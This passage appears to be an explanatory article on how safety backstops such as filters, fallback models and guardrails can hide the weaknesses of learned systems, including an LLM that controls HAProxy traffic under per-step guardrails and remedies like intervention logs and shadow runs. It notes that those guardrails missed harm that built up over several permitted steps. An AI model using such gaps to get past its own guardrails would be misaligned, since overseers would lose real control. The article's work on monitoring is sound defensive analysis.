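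Copying also allows a partial guarantee. For robots that can change speed instantly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove that if the policy never exceeds the filter's speed limit by more than ν, the robot goes at most ν/α into its safety margin. With ν = 0.1 metres a second and α = 1, that is 10 centimetres, so a 20-centimetre margin would be enough. The proof doesn't cover the drones in their flight tests, which can't change speed instantly, but in 17 of 18 flights without a filter, every drone reached its goal without contact.

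Engineers estimate the risk of a layered system by multiplying the failure rates of its layers, but this estimate is unreliable when the learned policy depends on the filter. Suppose the filter stops working in one episode in 1,000. With the policy in the first row, nearly every such failure leads to a collision, so the system effectively has one layer and collides about once in 1,000 episodes. Another policy in the study, which learned only from the actions the robots had carried out, collided in 8% of episodes without the filter. With the same filter, it would collide about once in 12,500 episodes.

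Training behind a filter can still be reasonable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce a policy's final performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. These results depend on the filter staying in place, so they may not hold if an operator later changes its limits or runs the policy on a machine without it.

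### Fallbacks around deployed models

Software teams add similar protection to the models that rank products, answer customers or detect fraud. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers about running models in production. Teams kept older or simpler models as fallbacks and added hand-written rules to correct or withhold bad answers.

Each rule may be sensible, but together they make the model harder to judge. A rule that blocks a known mistake also removes it from the results the team sees. After adding rules for a few years, the team may not know how well the model would do without them, or which ones are still useful.

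*Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) still gives a good reason to use fallback models, since one that doesn't use the faulty inputs will perform as well as before. If a fraud model loses its location data, for example, a simpler model based only on past purchases is unaffected. The same fault then doesn't disable both models, but the main model's failure is more likely to be hidden, because answers keep arriving and customers may not notice that they come from the weaker model.

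Some systems let the model decide when to hand a case to a person or a stronger model. *Lost in the Fallback* (2026), a study from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, found that models often made different decisions when the researchers expressed the same fallback rule in logically equivalent ways. Rewriting the instructions could therefore change the intervention rate even if the cases and the model stayed the same.

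Ordinary checks can miss many failures in a system built on language models. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 22 incidents in one such system where no useful warning reached a person. The system had 4,286 tests and 827 other checks, and all of them passed during most of the incidents. According to the follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), people discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output as a user would. They noticed, for instance, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived.

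The incidents are partly a record of what the tests missed, as acknowledged in the first study, so they don't show how many failures the tests prevented. They also come from one system. But they are a good reason not to treat a long list of passed tests as evidence that the output is sound.

An automated observer, built later to do some of this reading, found real problems but also had ten silent failures of its own during development. In one, the part that was supposed to enforce its findings did nothing. An observer based on a language model can share the weaknesses of the system it checks, so it needs its own tests.

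Averages can hide a decline even without a backstop. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its output fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Guardrails on a language model

The intervention rate is easiest to study when a system records both the proposed action and the one it carried out. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) reports 224 test runs that recorded both, using HAProxy, a program that distributes requests among servers. About a third of the servers in each test were permanently faulty and returned errors for 5% of requests.

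Every 10 seconds, a language model read the error rates and could reduce a server's share of traffic or *drain* the server (send it no new requests). Fixed guardrails allowed at most three actions and one drain at a time, and limited how much a server's share could change. The better models reduced errors by about 88% compared with leaving the traffic alone.

| Servers | Faulty servers | Decisions in which a guardrail acted | Plans to drain several servers at once |
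|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.56% | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.79% | 16 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.82% | 20 |
| 9 | 3 | 2.38% | 26 |

The guardrails acted about four times as often with three faulty servers as with one. With two faulty servers, the rate was nearly the same in groups of five and seven, so the number of faults seems to matter more than the size of the group.

More interventions don't necessarily mean more dangerous mistakes. With three faulty servers, draining two at once may be the right decision, and in the largest group 96% of the servers that the models drained were faulty. Many of these guardrail actions may therefore have only delayed a correct step by 10 or 20 seconds, which is short compared with the four minutes or more that the controllers typically took to drain all three.

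Chauhan and Pendyala argue that the limit of one drain at a time prevented the kind of overreaction behind the worst results, but they couldn't test this because they had no runs without guardrails. The worst result also counts against their argument. One small model, controlling three servers with the guardrails on, caused nearly eight times as many errors as leaving the traffic alone, even though no plan for three servers proposed more than one drain. Like the safety check in Alhazmi's chemical plant, the guardrails checked one step at a time, so they could not stop harm that built up over several permitted steps.

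An intervention rate of zero is also ambiguous. Two of the best models never triggered a guardrail, but neither did the smallest model, which never drained a server. The guardrails did not detect indecision either. In 149 runs the model drained exactly the right servers at some point, but in 83 of those it had reversed the decision by the end.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to record every action the learned part proposes next to the action the system carries out, and to have someone check the log. For the picture website, that means storing two server counts for each of 1,000 decisions a day, which takes almost no storage.

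A limit on daily interventions can reveal that the forecast has got worse. The website normally has 19 interventions a day. If forecast misses are unrelated to one another, the count will exceed a limit of 32 by chance about once in 450 days. If the forecast then becomes twice as bad, interventions will average 38 a day and exceed the limit on about four days in five. An alarm set at five visible failures a day would be far slower to detect the same decline. It would sound by chance about once in 270 days, and after the decline on only about one day in 19.

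Real misses often come in clusters, so one busy night could exceed the limit and trigger an unnecessary review. The operator can make this less likely by using a weekly count, but the warning will then come later. The operator should also set a minimum, because interventions can fall when a shared fault keeps the backstop from working or when the learned part has stopped doing anything. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck 14 times without prompting a review by anyone with the authority to change the system. A count above the limit or below the minimum should require such a review.

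Scoring the learned part separately from the backstop catches errors that never trigger the backstop, including forecasts that are too high. The forecast must predict something that the autoscaler's own actions don't change. Otherwise, a correct warning can look like a false alarm, as in MongoDB's example, where acting on a forecast prevented the overload it predicted.

A policy makes no forecasts to score, but an operator can run it *in shadow*, where it receives live readings and proposes actions that nobody carries out. Engineers can then examine where those actions differ from the active controller's. This takes extra computing and staff time, and it delays the benefits of a good policy. It also leaves a gap like the one in filtered training, because the active controller keeps the system out of trouble and the shadow policy is rarely tested in the situations where a mistake would matter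 most.

Those situations are best tested in a simulator with the backstop switched off. The tests on drones and robots found severe dependence on the backstop this way, and a similar test of SafeSABR showed that long stalls more than doubled without its safety check. Building a realistic simulator can be expensive, and the simulator may still leave out the condition that later causes trouble. Switching off the backstop in a live system would be more realistic, but is acceptable only where a failure would do little harm.

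People can also read a sample of the output. If 1% of 1,000 daily answers are wrong, someone who reads 20 a day has an 18% chance of seeing a wrong one on any day and about a 76% chance over a week. These figures assume the reader recognises wrong answers, which may take an expert.

These checks add work. In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 people who work with machine learning, respondents mentioned the extra effort of learning, setting up and managing monitoring tools. A small team would do best to start with the log and the limits, which take little effort, and save shadow runs and simulations for decisions where a hidden failure would have serious consequences.

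The backstop needs checks of its own, because an intervention log can't be used to tell whether it is ready for the next emergency. The simplest checks can be very quick. At Buncefield, looking at the test lever would have taken seconds, provided somebody on the site knew its working position.
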